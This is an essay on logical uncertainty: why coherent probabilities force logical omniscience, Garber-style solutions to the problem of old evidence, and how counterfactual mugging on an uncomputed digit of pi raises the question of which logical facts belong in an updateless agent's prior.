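# Logical uncertainty and which logical facts belong in an agent's prior

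## Logical uncertainty and what a prior is

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that logic and mathematics alone settle. Someone who has not computed the millionth digit of pi does not know whether it is even or odd, but the answer is a logical fact that can be found only by calculation, not by experiment. Epistemologists ask how confident a person may reasonably be in such a statement before working it out, and decision theorists ask how the person should act in the meantime. Both need an account of the prior, the probabilities a reasoner starts with, and in particular of which logical facts a prior should treat as known.

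An agent is anything that holds beliefs and chooses between actions. Suppose an agent has stored a list of theorems, including 1 + 1 = 2 and the infinity of the primes, and a short program that prints the digits of pi in order. It has never run the program as far as the millionth digit. The agent can look up 1 + 1 = 2, but it has to derive whether the millionth digit is even or odd. The program and the rules of arithmetic already determine the answer, but the agent has to carry out the steps to find it. Once it has derived the answer, it can add it to the list and look it up from then on.

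Some logical facts take little computation to derive, and others take more than anyone can do. A modern computer can find the millionth digit of pi within seconds, but nobody has the resources to compute the digit in place 10^100, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. Yuan therefore gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random. Mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi, and even a proof would not make this digit random. The estimate is still sensible, as is the guess that a very large number N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

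### Why coherent probabilities leave no room for it

The standard theory of rational confidence cannot accommodate these estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the theory as having two parts. The laws of probability restrict which degrees of belief a person may hold together, and a further rule governs how those degrees change with evidence. Dogramaci's *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018) states the laws as three axioms. Every logical truth has probability 1, no proposition has a negative probability, and if two propositions logically exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Probabilities that obey these axioms are called coherent.

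It takes only a few lines to derive certainty about every theorem from these axioms. Suppose the millionth digit is even, and let E be the statement that it is. Let T be the conjunction of the axioms and definitions used in a proof of E (there are finitely many, since a proof is finite), and let the agent be certain of T.

1. E follows from T, so "T and not-E" is a contradiction and has probability 0.
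2. By the third axiom, P(T) = P(T and E) + P(T and not-E). Since P(T) = 1, P(T and E) = 1.
3. E is at least as probable as "T and E", so P(E) = 1.

If the digit is odd, the same steps give P(E) = 0. A credence of 1/2 breaks the probability axioms either way. The argument requires only that a proof exists, whether or not anyone has found it. A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic is therefore certain of all their consequences. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. Dogramaci asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's last theorem before anyone had proved it, and notes that the first proof Andrew Wiles presented publicly contained an error.

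Coherence permits some doubt in mathematics, but of the wrong kind. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is Gaifman's, that coherent probabilities amount to a distribution over models, the structures in which all the axioms hold. An agent that accepts Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, can coherently doubt whether those axioms are consistent, because the statement that they are is true in some models and false in others. The digits of pi are the same in every model, so the agent cannot coherently doubt them.

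The usual argument against keeping the 50/50 credence and dropping the axioms is the Dutch book argument, which Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, treats as one of the main sources of pressure towards omniscience. An agent that gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 1/2 should be willing to pay nearly 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the ticket is worthless in every logically possible world, so the agent has bought a certain loss. Pettigrew responds with the example of a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and is checking a formula known as Peirce's law. The student starts out unsure and grows more confident with each of the four rows. Pettigrew doesn't consider this irrational, and hardly anyone would. Only someone who has already done the calculation can see that the ticket is a certain loss, so the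 loss is better evidence that ignorance can lose an agent money than that the agent has reasoned badly.

An agent that gave probability 1/2 to every statement it had not yet checked would also lose money. It would pay about $5 for ten tickets, one for each possible value of the digit, and collect exactly $1 whatever the digit turned out to be. This is a small example of Demski's point in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* that a prior ignorant of logic has to include some nonsense, but cannot simply assign 1/2 to everything, because without more structure it gives no reasonable results.

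### Updating, policies and a wager on a coin

When a reasoner learns a piece of evidence E, it normally updates its prior by replacing the probability of each hypothesis H with P(H and E) / P(E). Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, uses the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before the first draw, the probability of red is 1/2. If the first ball is red and stays out of the urn, the observation eliminates every world in which the first ball was white. Four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the probability that the second ball is red falls to 4/9.

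*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a video-game player, Alexei, who can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what each possible game would do if he pressed a given button, and each observation rules out some games. A real reasoner is smaller than the world it thinks about, and is uncertain both about which world it is in and about what each possible world implies. When it works out that the millionth digit is even, it rules out no consistent world, because the digit was never odd in any of them. A prior that gives the digit an equal probability of being even or odd must therefore give half its weight to logically impossible worlds.

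An agent can use its prior to calculate the expected value of an action, which is the average value of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is a rule for what to do given each thing the agent might observe or compute. In most situations, judging single actions and judging whole policies lead to the same choice. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a situation in which they lead to different choices.

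Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the person $10,000, but only if they would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega now appears, reports that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
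| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy. After the toss, an agent that updates gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 drops out of the sum, and paying loses $100 while refusing loses nothing. In Nesov's setup, the person learns about the game only after the coin has landed, so could not have signed a contract beforehand, and will never meet Omega again, so has no reputation to protect. Agents that follow causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it brings about, or evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what it is evidence for, refuse to pay. According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, both kinds of agent would have seen the value of agreeing if asked in advance.

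An updateless agent pays. It selects the policy with the highest expected value by its prior and then follows that policy whatever it learns. Dai gave the idea its first general statement, five months after Nesov's post, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out a refined version in two steps. For every possible policy f the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

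where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of a history if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how much the agent values that history. It picks the policy f* with the largest total. Then, when some input X arrives, it does what f* prescribes for X. The first step does not depend on X at all, and so the news that the coin came up tails has no way of changing the ranking.

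An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In the urn example, Dai rewards the agent for accurate predictions and asks which policy has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. The best policy always gives the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An updateless agent adopts this policy, so it makes the same predictions as an updating agent. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described learning from this standpoint as reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

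The main argument for being updateless concerns agents that can alter themselves. If an updating agent could rewrite its way of deciding before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays, because by its own estimate the rewrite is worth $4,950. The updateless agent's policy already says to pay, so at least in this case it has reflective stability, meaning it has no desire to replace its own way of deciding. Reflective stability requires more than keeping to one's plans. What philosophers call a "sophisticated" chooser foresees that it will refuse on tails and plans accordingly, so it never breaks a plan. But as Dai observed in the same discussion, it would still rewrite itself before the toss if it could.

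This argument need not persuade someone who thinks a rational agent should do what is best given everything it now knows. The coin has landed, and paying the $100 gains the agent nothing. Such a person can accept that being disposed to pay would have been useful but deny that this makes paying rational, just as one can admit that a false belief would have been convenient and still reject it. The argument has most force for an agent that can rewrite itself, or for whoever is designing one, because they can actually choose before the toss.

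### What the prior already contains

Even with an ordinary coin, whether the agent should pay depends on which of its observations the prior includes. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, the policy of paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better only when p is below about one third. Several readers replied that No-mega is irrelevant because, in the story, Omega has appeared and No-mega has not. But the agent learned this by observation, just as it learned how the coin fell. Another commenter asked, in effect, why a prior that may include Omega's arrival shouldn't also include the result of the toss, in which case paying only loses money. Nesov's $4,950 comes from a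 prior that treats the rules of the game as known and the result of the toss as unknown.

For a coin toss, "the agent's earlier state of knowledge" at least has a natural meaning, since there was a time before the toss, but logical facts don't become true at any particular time. If Omega instead bases its offer on the parity of an uncomputed digit of pi, the earlier state could be the agent's state before running the program that computes the digit, before learning what pi is, or before doing any arithmetic. Dai recognized this gap from the start. His agent is not logically omniscient, and when it needs probabilities for mathematical statements, it calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for a solution to what he described as an open problem.

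A prior contains a logical fact if it gives no weight to worlds in which that fact is false. A prior that contains every logical fact is coherent and already assigns probability 0 or 1 to each digit of pi being even, but no agent with limited time could compute it. An agent whose prior contains no logical facts cannot choose a policy, because comparing policies takes arithmetic. For example, it is a logical fact that 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and an agent that left this open would have no reason to prefer paying to refusing.

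The prior an agent decides from has to contain some logical facts but not all of them, and logic does not determine which. A rule that admits whatever follows from the prior's contents by one easy step would admit every consequence in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematical proof, because easy steps can be chained. Dogramaci explains this for the closely related case of what a rational person must believe. A rule that admits only the theorems the agent has stored would make the prior depend on what the agent happened to work on. Even 1 + 1 = 2 needs a reason to be included. It might belong in the prior because the agent has stored it, because deriving it takes almost no computation, or because no two policies can be compared without it, and each of these reasons would admit a different set of facts.

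## 1967 to 2012: philosophers on reasoners who do not know every theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage wrote the best-known axioms for rational choice under uncertainty and was among the first to object that they require too much calculation. In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

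Suppose the prize is $1 for saying correctly whether the digit is even or odd, and computing the digit costs $5. To someone with a credence of 1/2, a guess is worth 50 cents and knowing the answer is worth $1. Computing the digit gains 50 cents and costs $5, so a sensible person guesses. But this calculation uses a credence of 1/2, which the theory forbids. A person who satisfied the axioms would already be certain of the digit and would see no value in computing it. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox. One source of trouble is that working out whether a calculation is worth its cost is another calculation, which has a cost of its own.

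### Coherence relative to what a person knows

Ian Hacking replied in the same issue, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He kept the idea that a rational person avoids bets that are certain to lose, but changed what counts as possible. Hacking called a proposition possible for a person if that person does not know it is false. Someone who has not computed the digit does not know that it is even, so "the digit is odd" remains possible for them, and paying 50 cents for a ticket on it is no longer incoherent. Paying $5 for ten tickets that together return exactly $1 is still incoherent, because anyone who knows what a digit is can see that the loss is certain.

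Hacking also refused to assume that people know whatever follows from what they know. Someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the inference, yet not know q because they have never put the two facts together. So someone can know a few axioms without knowing every theorem that follows from them.

On Hacking's proposal, a person who has not noticed that "A and B" implies A could coherently think the conjunction more likely than A alone. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, objected that such a theory keeps little of the mathematical structure that makes probability useful, and that it makes coherence depend on knowledge, a notion that raises philosophical difficulties of its own. The proposal also implies that a prior contains whatever logical facts the person knows at the time, so two people who have spent their lives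 on different calculations start from different logical facts without either having made a mistake.

### Old evidence and the orbit of Mercury

Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980) showed that logical omniscience, the subject of Savage's complaint, causes trouble in ordinary science as well as in bets on digits. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly from one orbit to the next, and Newtonian astronomy left about 43 seconds of arc per century of this shift unexplained. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it, and physicists count this among the best early evidence for his theory.

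Let T be general relativity and E the statement that Mercury's orbit shifts as astronomers had measured. By Bayes' theorem, P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E). Everyone was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1. E stays certain when T is assumed, so P(E | T) = 1 too. Hence P(T | E) = P(T), and the shift gives general relativity no support. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Garber traced the absurd result to logical omniscience. Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit, and his confidence rose when he discovered that his equations yield it. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen this as soon as he wrote them down. Glymour's conclusion is right for someone who designs a theory to produce E, since that person learns nothing by confirming that it does. Garber also found it absurd that the standard theory treats ignorance of the smallest prime above a million as irrational,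 but ignorance of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress as ordinary.

His remedy depends on a modest view of what a probability function is for. He compares it to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. For Mercury these are T, E and a third sentence, "T entails E", written T ⊢ E. The calculator treats all three as unanalysed units, and a possible world is any way of marking them true or false. Some of these worlds mark T ⊢ E false, so the scientist can give it a probability between 0 and 1 and still satisfy the probability axioms. To make the new sentence behave something like entailment, Garber adds one condition:

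P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

In words, anyone who is certain of A, and certain that A entails B, must be certain of B.

Garber's numerical example uses abstract letters but applies directly to Mercury. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate what Einstein believed. Since E is certain, the probabilities of four cases add up to 1.

| | T entails E | T does not entail E | Total |
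|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Before the derivation, the physicist gives general relativity (T) a probability of 0.4. The physicist then updates on the derived theorem in the same way as on an observation, by eliminating the cases in which T does not entail E. The remaining cases had a total probability of 0.4, and those in which T is true had 0.3, so the probability of T rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If the physicist had instead proved that T does not entail E, the probability of T would have fallen to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17.

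The statistician I. J. Good had suggested a different method, in which a person who learns that T entails E sets P(E | T) to 1 and then adjusts any other credences that no longer fit. Garber notes that this fails for old evidence, the case at issue, because P(E | T) is already 1 and the derivation therefore leaves the physicist's credences unchanged.

### Which entailments start as known

Garber's physicist still knows a lot of logic. The probability axioms require certainty about every tautology of the small language, meaning every sentence that is true however its units are marked. Peirce's law is a tautology, so the student in the previous section who works through its truth table would still be irrational on Garber's account. Garber's method allows doubt only about facts that the calculator treats as units.

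Whoever sets up the problem decides what to require beyond the tautologies. One optional rule would give A ⊢ B probability 1 whenever "if A then B" is a tautology. Garber sees no particular reason to adopt this rule, though he thinks it would do little harm. Another would require A ⊢ C to be at least as probable as A ⊢ B and B ⊢ C together, which makes the physicist respect chains of entailments. He warns that every such rule reduces the freedom to be uncertain and moves the physicist closer to logical omniscience.

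He has to reject the natural-looking rule that anyone certain of "if A then B" must be certain that A entails B. The physicist is certain of E, and therefore of "if T then E" for any theory T, even one unrelated to E. The rule would then give T ⊢ E probability 1 from the start, so nobody could learn it, and the problem of old evidence would return. His solution works only because he decided in advance which logical facts to leave open.

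Garber's main condition does not determine what T ⊢ E means, either. He points out in a note that the condition also holds if one reads "A ⊢ B" as "A and B". T ⊢ E gets its meaning from the physicist's practice of marking it true only on finding a derivation, and the probability function does not represent that practice.

### When does a theory gain?

The main objection to Garber is that he shows only that suitable probabilities exist. Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, points out that Garber states no conditions under which learning T ⊢ E should raise the probability of T. It is easy to construct a prior for which learning it lowers that probability. One such prior keeps the table's row and column totals but has 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row. The physicist still begins with 0.4 for general relativity and 0.4 for the entailment,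 and Garber's condition still holds, but deriving the orbit of Mercury lowers the physicist's confidence in general relativity from 0.4 to 0.25.

Garber knew this, and notes that T gains probability if and only if T ⊢ E is more probable supposing T is true than supposing T is false. He admits that he could not find an illuminating description of when this holds. A parallel condition applies to ordinary evidence, but there the theory usually helps, because it specifies how probable the evidence is. General relativity does not specify how probable it is that general relativity entails something, and whether the entailment holds does not depend on whether the theory is true.

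Richard Jeffrey tried to supply the missing condition in the same year. Let A be "T entails E" and B "T entails not-E". He assumes that T does not entail both, so the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B). Since E is certain, T cannot be true if it entails not-E, so P(T and B) = 0. His additional assumption is that P(T | A or B) is at least P(T), which means that learning that T has some definite consequence for Mercury, without learning which, does not make T less credible. It follows that

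P(T and A) ≥ P(T) × [P(A) + P(B)],

and dividing by P(A) gives

P(T | A) ≥ P(T) × [1 + P(B)/P(A)],

which is greater than P(T) as long as B has some probability. So the theory gains.

Sprenger reports an odd consequence that John Earman noticed. If the physicist initially thinks A and B equally probable, the last line implies that T's probability at least doubles, so it cannot have started above 1/2. The solution would therefore exclude theories that were already probable, for no evident reason. Sprenger's own, more fundamental objection is to Jeffrey's defense of his assumption. Jeffrey had cited Newton, for whom the fact that his theory would imply something about the tides was a reason to keep working with it. Sprenger argues that this is a good reason to pursue a theory but not to think it true. A theory that makes more claims about the world can be wrong in more ways, which on Karl Popper's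 view makes it less probable.

Earman considered assuming instead that the physicist is certain from the start that T settles the matter one way or the other, but he admitted that this does not fit the history. Einstein's paper on Mercury did not prove that the solution he used was the only one fitting the conditions of the problem, so even Einstein had not completely established the entailment.

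Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, relaxed some of the usual assumptions, and Sprenger also offered a more general Garber-style solution. Kinney, in *Inductive Explanation and Garber-Style Solutions to the Problem of Old Evidence*, argues that both are either unsound or under-motivated. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this kind can solve the problem, and that the classical theory already had a straightforward solution. These objections concern Garber's explanation of scientific confirmation. They do not affect his more basic result, that a person can be uncertain about chosen logical facts and obey the probability axioms over a small language. How the person then responds to a proof depends on the joint probabilities in the prior, which the axioms do not fix.

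### A limited set of sentences and deductions

Garber treats a mathematical claim as a unit and ignores its inner structure. Haim Gaifman, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), keeps that structure but gives his reasoner a finite set of sentences and counts only deductions whose lines all belong to that set. The reasoner's probabilities must be coherent with respect to those deductions, but they need not reflect anything that can be proved only by using sentences outside the set.

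For example, a hundred-digit number N is prime with a probability of about 1/230 by the usual estimate. Suppose the set contains "N is prime", "N is even" and "N is divisible by 3", and the short deductions showing that N is not prime if it is even or divisible by 3. The reasoner sees from the last digit that N is odd. Half of all numbers are odd and nearly all primes are, so the probability that N is prime doubles to about 1/115. Adding up the digits then shows that N is not divisible by 3, which raises the probability to about 1/77. Each of these probabilities is coherent with the deductions in the set. A full test of whether N is prime involves many more sentences, which the set leaves out. If the reasoner adds them and the deductions that connect them, the probability has to become 0 or 1.

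The limit also keeps easy inferences from chaining until they reach every theorem, because a chain breaks at the first line outside the set. A reasoner must still take each easy step, but must follow a chain of a million steps only if the set contains all the intermediate results.

Someone still has to choose the set, and Gaifman makes the choice depend on what the reasoner is working on and what resources are available. That is reasonable as a description of human thought, since a mathematician checking a proof and a gambler pricing a ticket attend to different deductions. It is less helpful to anyone who wants a single prior, because two reasoners with the same axioms and evidence can use different sets and disagree about N, even though each is coherent by their own set.

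### Measuring how incoherent a person is

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane returned to Savage's question in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012) and kept the standard unchanged. They use the same possible worlds, so a credence of 1/2 in "the digit is even" remains incoherent. They treat the person's uncertainty as the gap between the person's betting rates and coherent ones, and they measure that gap by how much a bookmaker could be certain to win from the person, relative to the stakes.

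If the digit is even, someone who prices a $1 ticket on "even" at 50 cents will sell it at that price and is certain to lose 50 cents. Someone who prices it at 90 cents loses only 10. Both are incoherent, but the second person is much less so, and thinking about mathematics can therefore make a person less incoherent.

Part of that thinking can be ordinary statistics. If a person scatters points at random over a square containing a quarter circle whose radius is the side of the square, the share of points that land inside the quarter circle tends towards pi/4. The person can treat this long-run share as unknown, spread some initial credence over the values between 0 and 1, and update by Bayes' theorem as the points fall. The initial spread is incoherent, because pi/4 is a fixed number. But the rule that gives the probability of each pattern of points for each possible share is coherent, and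 updating with it moves the person's credence towards the true value as the points accumulate.

Determining a particular digit of pi by sampling can take a very large number of points, because the random error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. Fixing the sixth decimal with reasonable confidence takes roughly a hundred trillion points, and each further decimal takes about a hundred times more. Sampling also needs a coherent rule linking the data to the unknown quantity. For pi, the rule comes from geometry, but nobody has such a rule for Fermat's last theorem. The person must also know one logical fact before the learning starts, namely that the quarter circle covers pi/4 of the square.

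Keeping the standard strict has another drawback for someone who has to act. The measure can be used to grade a set of credences, but not to decide which incoherent credences to start with or how to choose while they remain incoherent. Suppose a person has proved that the digit is even exactly when some other statement F is true, but has not used that proof in setting credences, and gives 0.5 to the digit's being even and 0.7 to F. The same $1 ticket is then worth 50 cents or 70 cents to that person, depending on whether it is described as a bet on the digit or on F. Savage's bettor could use the measure to find how far the 50-cent guess falls short of coherence, but would still need to look elsewhere for a reason to guess.

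### Acting on an earlier credence

None of these philosophers says that anyone should keep using a credence after learning the theorem that overturns it. Garber's physicist moves from 0.4 to 0.75 and stays there. The closest thing to a return to an earlier state is Howson's proposal, from the 1980s, for explaining why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for general relativity when both are already known. As Sprenger explains it, Howson removes the evidence E from what the person knows and asks how much learning E now would raise the probability of the theory T. Charles Chihara objected that one cannot simply delete E from a body of knowledge that contains all its own consequences, because the rest may still imply E. Astronomers who tried to forget the shift in Mercury's orbit could recover it from their records of the planet's positions. Anyone who wants to reconstruct what an agent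 believed before it knew a theorem faces the same difficulty.

Howson used the earlier credences to judge evidence and did not suggest that a physicist should bet by them. There is no reason to do so when only the digit itself is at stake, because someone who has computed an even digit and pays 50 cents for a ticket on "odd" would lose the 50 cents. The philosophers from Savage to Seidenfeld and his colleagues ask how a person should hold and revise credences about logical facts, but not whether an agent should ever act on the credences it held before it learned a theorem.

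## 2009 to 2012: a wager on an uncomputed digit of pi

Decision theorists began to ask in 2009 whether an agent should act on credences it held before it learned a theorem, when Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin toss in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega announces that it has just found the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would hand over $100 on an even digit. Later writers call this counterlogical mugging.

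Nesov considered this case essentially the same as the coin case and thought an agent should pay in both. He was more confident of this for an artificial agent than for a human, and admitted that he had changed his mind more than once. He wrote the post to attack the obvious objection that heads was a real possibility before the toss, whereas the $10,000 in the pi version belongs to a world that contradicts arithmetic.

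### The sense in which an even digit could be odd

Nesov looks at the wager from Omega's side. Suppose Omega uses the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. Because the digit is odd, Omega has to decide whether to pay the $10,000, which depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even. Omega can't find this out just by running the agent's program. An agent might follow the rule "hand over $100 if the digit is odd, otherwise refuse". Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, so this agent will never pay. But if Omega runs the program as it stands, the program calculates that the digit is odd and offers the $100.

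Omega therefore edits the program before running it. It finds the step that tests whether the digit is odd and replaces the result, "true", with "false". The edited program refuses to pay, and Omega keeps the $10,000. With a coin, Omega makes the same kind of edit, reversing the agent's information about how the coin landed. The coin has already landed by then, so its result is as fixed as the digit. In both cases, "it could have been different" means one can change a piece of the agent's information and work out what the agent would then do.

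An agent needs this sense of "could" to make any choice. If the agent is a deterministic program, its decision is a logical fact, determined by its code and input. It considers both paying and refusing, though one of them is logically impossible. Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to LessWrong, showed in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) how the word can have a workable meaning for a deterministic program's own actions. He warned that the method fails when one agent uses it to reason about another. It also supplies no rule for digits of pi. Still, it shows that reasoning about logically impossible alternatives can make sense.

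The edit is harder for a digit than for a coin. The agent stores the coin's result in one place, but its knowledge of the digit comes from a calculation that may be scattered through the program. Nesov suggested that the question determines which calculation to change. He also offered a version that needs no false arithmetic, in which the digit's position changes instead of its value. Omega asks what the agent would do if the question had been about the 10,000th digit, which really is even, instead of the 10,001st.

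Wei Dai asked in the comments whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0. Omega would then have to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov answered that a remote digit of pi is easy to isolate because little of what an agent knows depends on it, whereas the evenness of small numbers affects nearly everything. He expected changing the evenness of 0 to be much harder but saw no difference in principle. Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit in decimal would get 38. A computer working in binary would still get 39, because it multiplies 13 by 3 without using 3 × 3. The consequences of a false statement of arithmetic therefore depend on how the agent calculates.

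Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the digit were even. The answer depends on how Omega works, and an agent that knew Omega's code would rewrite itself so that Omega reached whatever verdict earned the reward. No single way of deciding could then be reflectively stable for every possible Omega. This problem does not arise if Omega asks what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can then run the agent's program on that message.

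Dai also found a way to justify paying while accepting that the digit could not have been different. An agent that calculates that the digit is even may be the real agent or a copy that Omega has edited to get that result. It can't tell which, so it should act as if it did not know the digit. This argument works only if Omega predicts by running a copy. If Omega studies the code without running it, the agent has no reason to suspect that it is a copy.

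### Dai's agent computes the digit and refuses

Dai had published his original updateless decision theory earlier the same year in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The theory treats an agent as a program S that receives all its memories and sensory data as an input X and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S. If S returns "pay" on X, so does every part of the world that runs S on X or runs a different program with logically the same behavior. A choice made now can bear on an earlier prediction because an accurate model of S must give the same answer as S. In Yudkowsky's theory, outlined the same month in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), an agent likewise chooses as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

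S starts with a fixed list of the world-programs it cares about and a weight for each. When it receives X, it uses its mathematical intuition subroutine to estimate, for each possible output, how the programs would run if it returned that output. It then returns the output with the highest expected value. It never sets a program's weight to zero. Dai represents the coin version of the mugging as two runs of one short program, one for each way the coin can land, each with a weight of 1/2, so S pays.

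If the 10,000th digit of pi replaces the coin, there is only one run. If S has time to compute the digit, its subroutine determines that the digit is even and that the branch with the $10,000 never executes. Paying then loses $100 and gains nothing, so S refuses. The weights on its list haven't changed, but its estimate of what the program does has. Dai's agent, though updateless about its observations, therefore still updates on the results of its computations.

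The refined version that McAllister writes out, in which the agent selects a whole policy before receiving any input, has the same gap. The digit is not an input, and the agent can compute it while comparing policies. S would pay if its list contained a separate mugging for each position in pi, as in Nesov's version with a random position, because many of those digits are odd. But the other digits would then justify the payment, and an agent that cares about only one digit would still refuse.

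A comment under Dai's post proposes a simpler rule that an agent should do what its creator would have wanted. The agent imagines that its creator had enough time and computing power to list the best output for every possible input, and it returns the output listed for the input it received. Under this rule the agent pays if the wager is on a coin. The rule is ambiguous if the wager is on a digit of pi, because a creator with that much computing power could have computed the digit too.

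### A program that will know more than its author

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (March 2012), Slepnev removed this ambiguity by imagining an author who cannot compute the digit. He was responding to Dai's problem about a bargain between a paperclip maker and a staple maker.

1. A good way of deciding always does what the agent would have committed itself to in advance.
2. An agent can commit itself in advance by writing a program to act for it.
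3. Suppose an agent has to write a program P that will face the mugging on the millionth digit of pi. Omega will ask P for $100 if the digit is even, and will pay $10,000 if it is odd and P would have paid. The agent can't compute the digit, P will have all the computing power it needs, and the agent receives whatever P wins or loses.
4. The agent has only one bit to supply, namely whether P pays when asked.
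5. Choosing "pay" means accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An agent that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 accepts this bet and writes a program that pays. P hands over the $100 even after it has proved that the digit is even, when the fact is as plain to it as 2 + 2 = 4. By step 1, an agent that has computed the digit for itself must pay too.

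The argument does not need a credence of exactly 1/2. If q is the prior probability that the digit is odd, a program that pays is worth

10,000 × q − 100 × (1 − q) = 10,100 × q − 100

dollars, and a program that refuses is worth nothing. Paying is better whenever q is above 100/10,100, or about 1%.

| Prior probability that the digit is odd | Expected value of a program that pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
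| 5% | $405 |
| 1% | $1 |
| 0.1% | −$89.90 |
| 0 | −$100 |

An author whose rough calculation makes them 95% sure that the digit is even should still write a program that pays. The program should refuse only if the author is nearly certain. When Omega asks for the money, the digit is even, so a prior that contains the digit gives q = 0 and the agent refuses. Whether the agent pays can therefore depend on whether its prior contains the digit, even when the size of the reward, Omega's reliability and the agent's later knowledge are the same.

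Few people would dispute the advice to the author in steps 3 to 5, who doesn't know the digit. The dispute is over step 1, which applies that advice to an agent that does know it. One reader asked for a proof that doing what one would have committed to always beats the alternatives. Another replied that there can't be one, because in some possible world an agent might be punished for exactly that behavior. As with the ordinary coin, the argument is strongest for someone designing an agent. According to a further comment, a logical prior is very likely the right answer for a designer, but Dai's question of how an existing agent should decide is much harder. Slepnev's result is therefore limited, because an agent that knows the digit and never had an ignorant author has no earlier estimate to follow unless someone constructs one for it.

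Slepnev concluded that a designer may have to give an agent a logical prior at the start, and that the agent must then follow it forever. He called this a very tall order.

### Objections to paying

One reader argued that the wager is not well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to know what the agent would have done after checking that it is even, but an agent that checks correctly will find that it is odd. Slepnev conceded that Omega has to reason about an impossible world just as the agent does, and that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it. He welcomed another reader's suggestion that Omega compare the lengths of proofs.

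Yudkowsky and Soares later called this kind of difficulty technical rather than philosophical. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is of limited help, because the mathematicians don't know which of the two is the contradiction, while Omega knows which claim about the digit is false. Soares and Fallenstein had written in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that nobody yet had a fully satisfactory formal account of logical counterfactuals. But Omega doesn't need one in Slepnev's simplest case, where P consists of the single instruction "pay when asked", because it can read the instruction without supposing anything false about pi. The objection applies to agents that compute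 the digit and then react to it.

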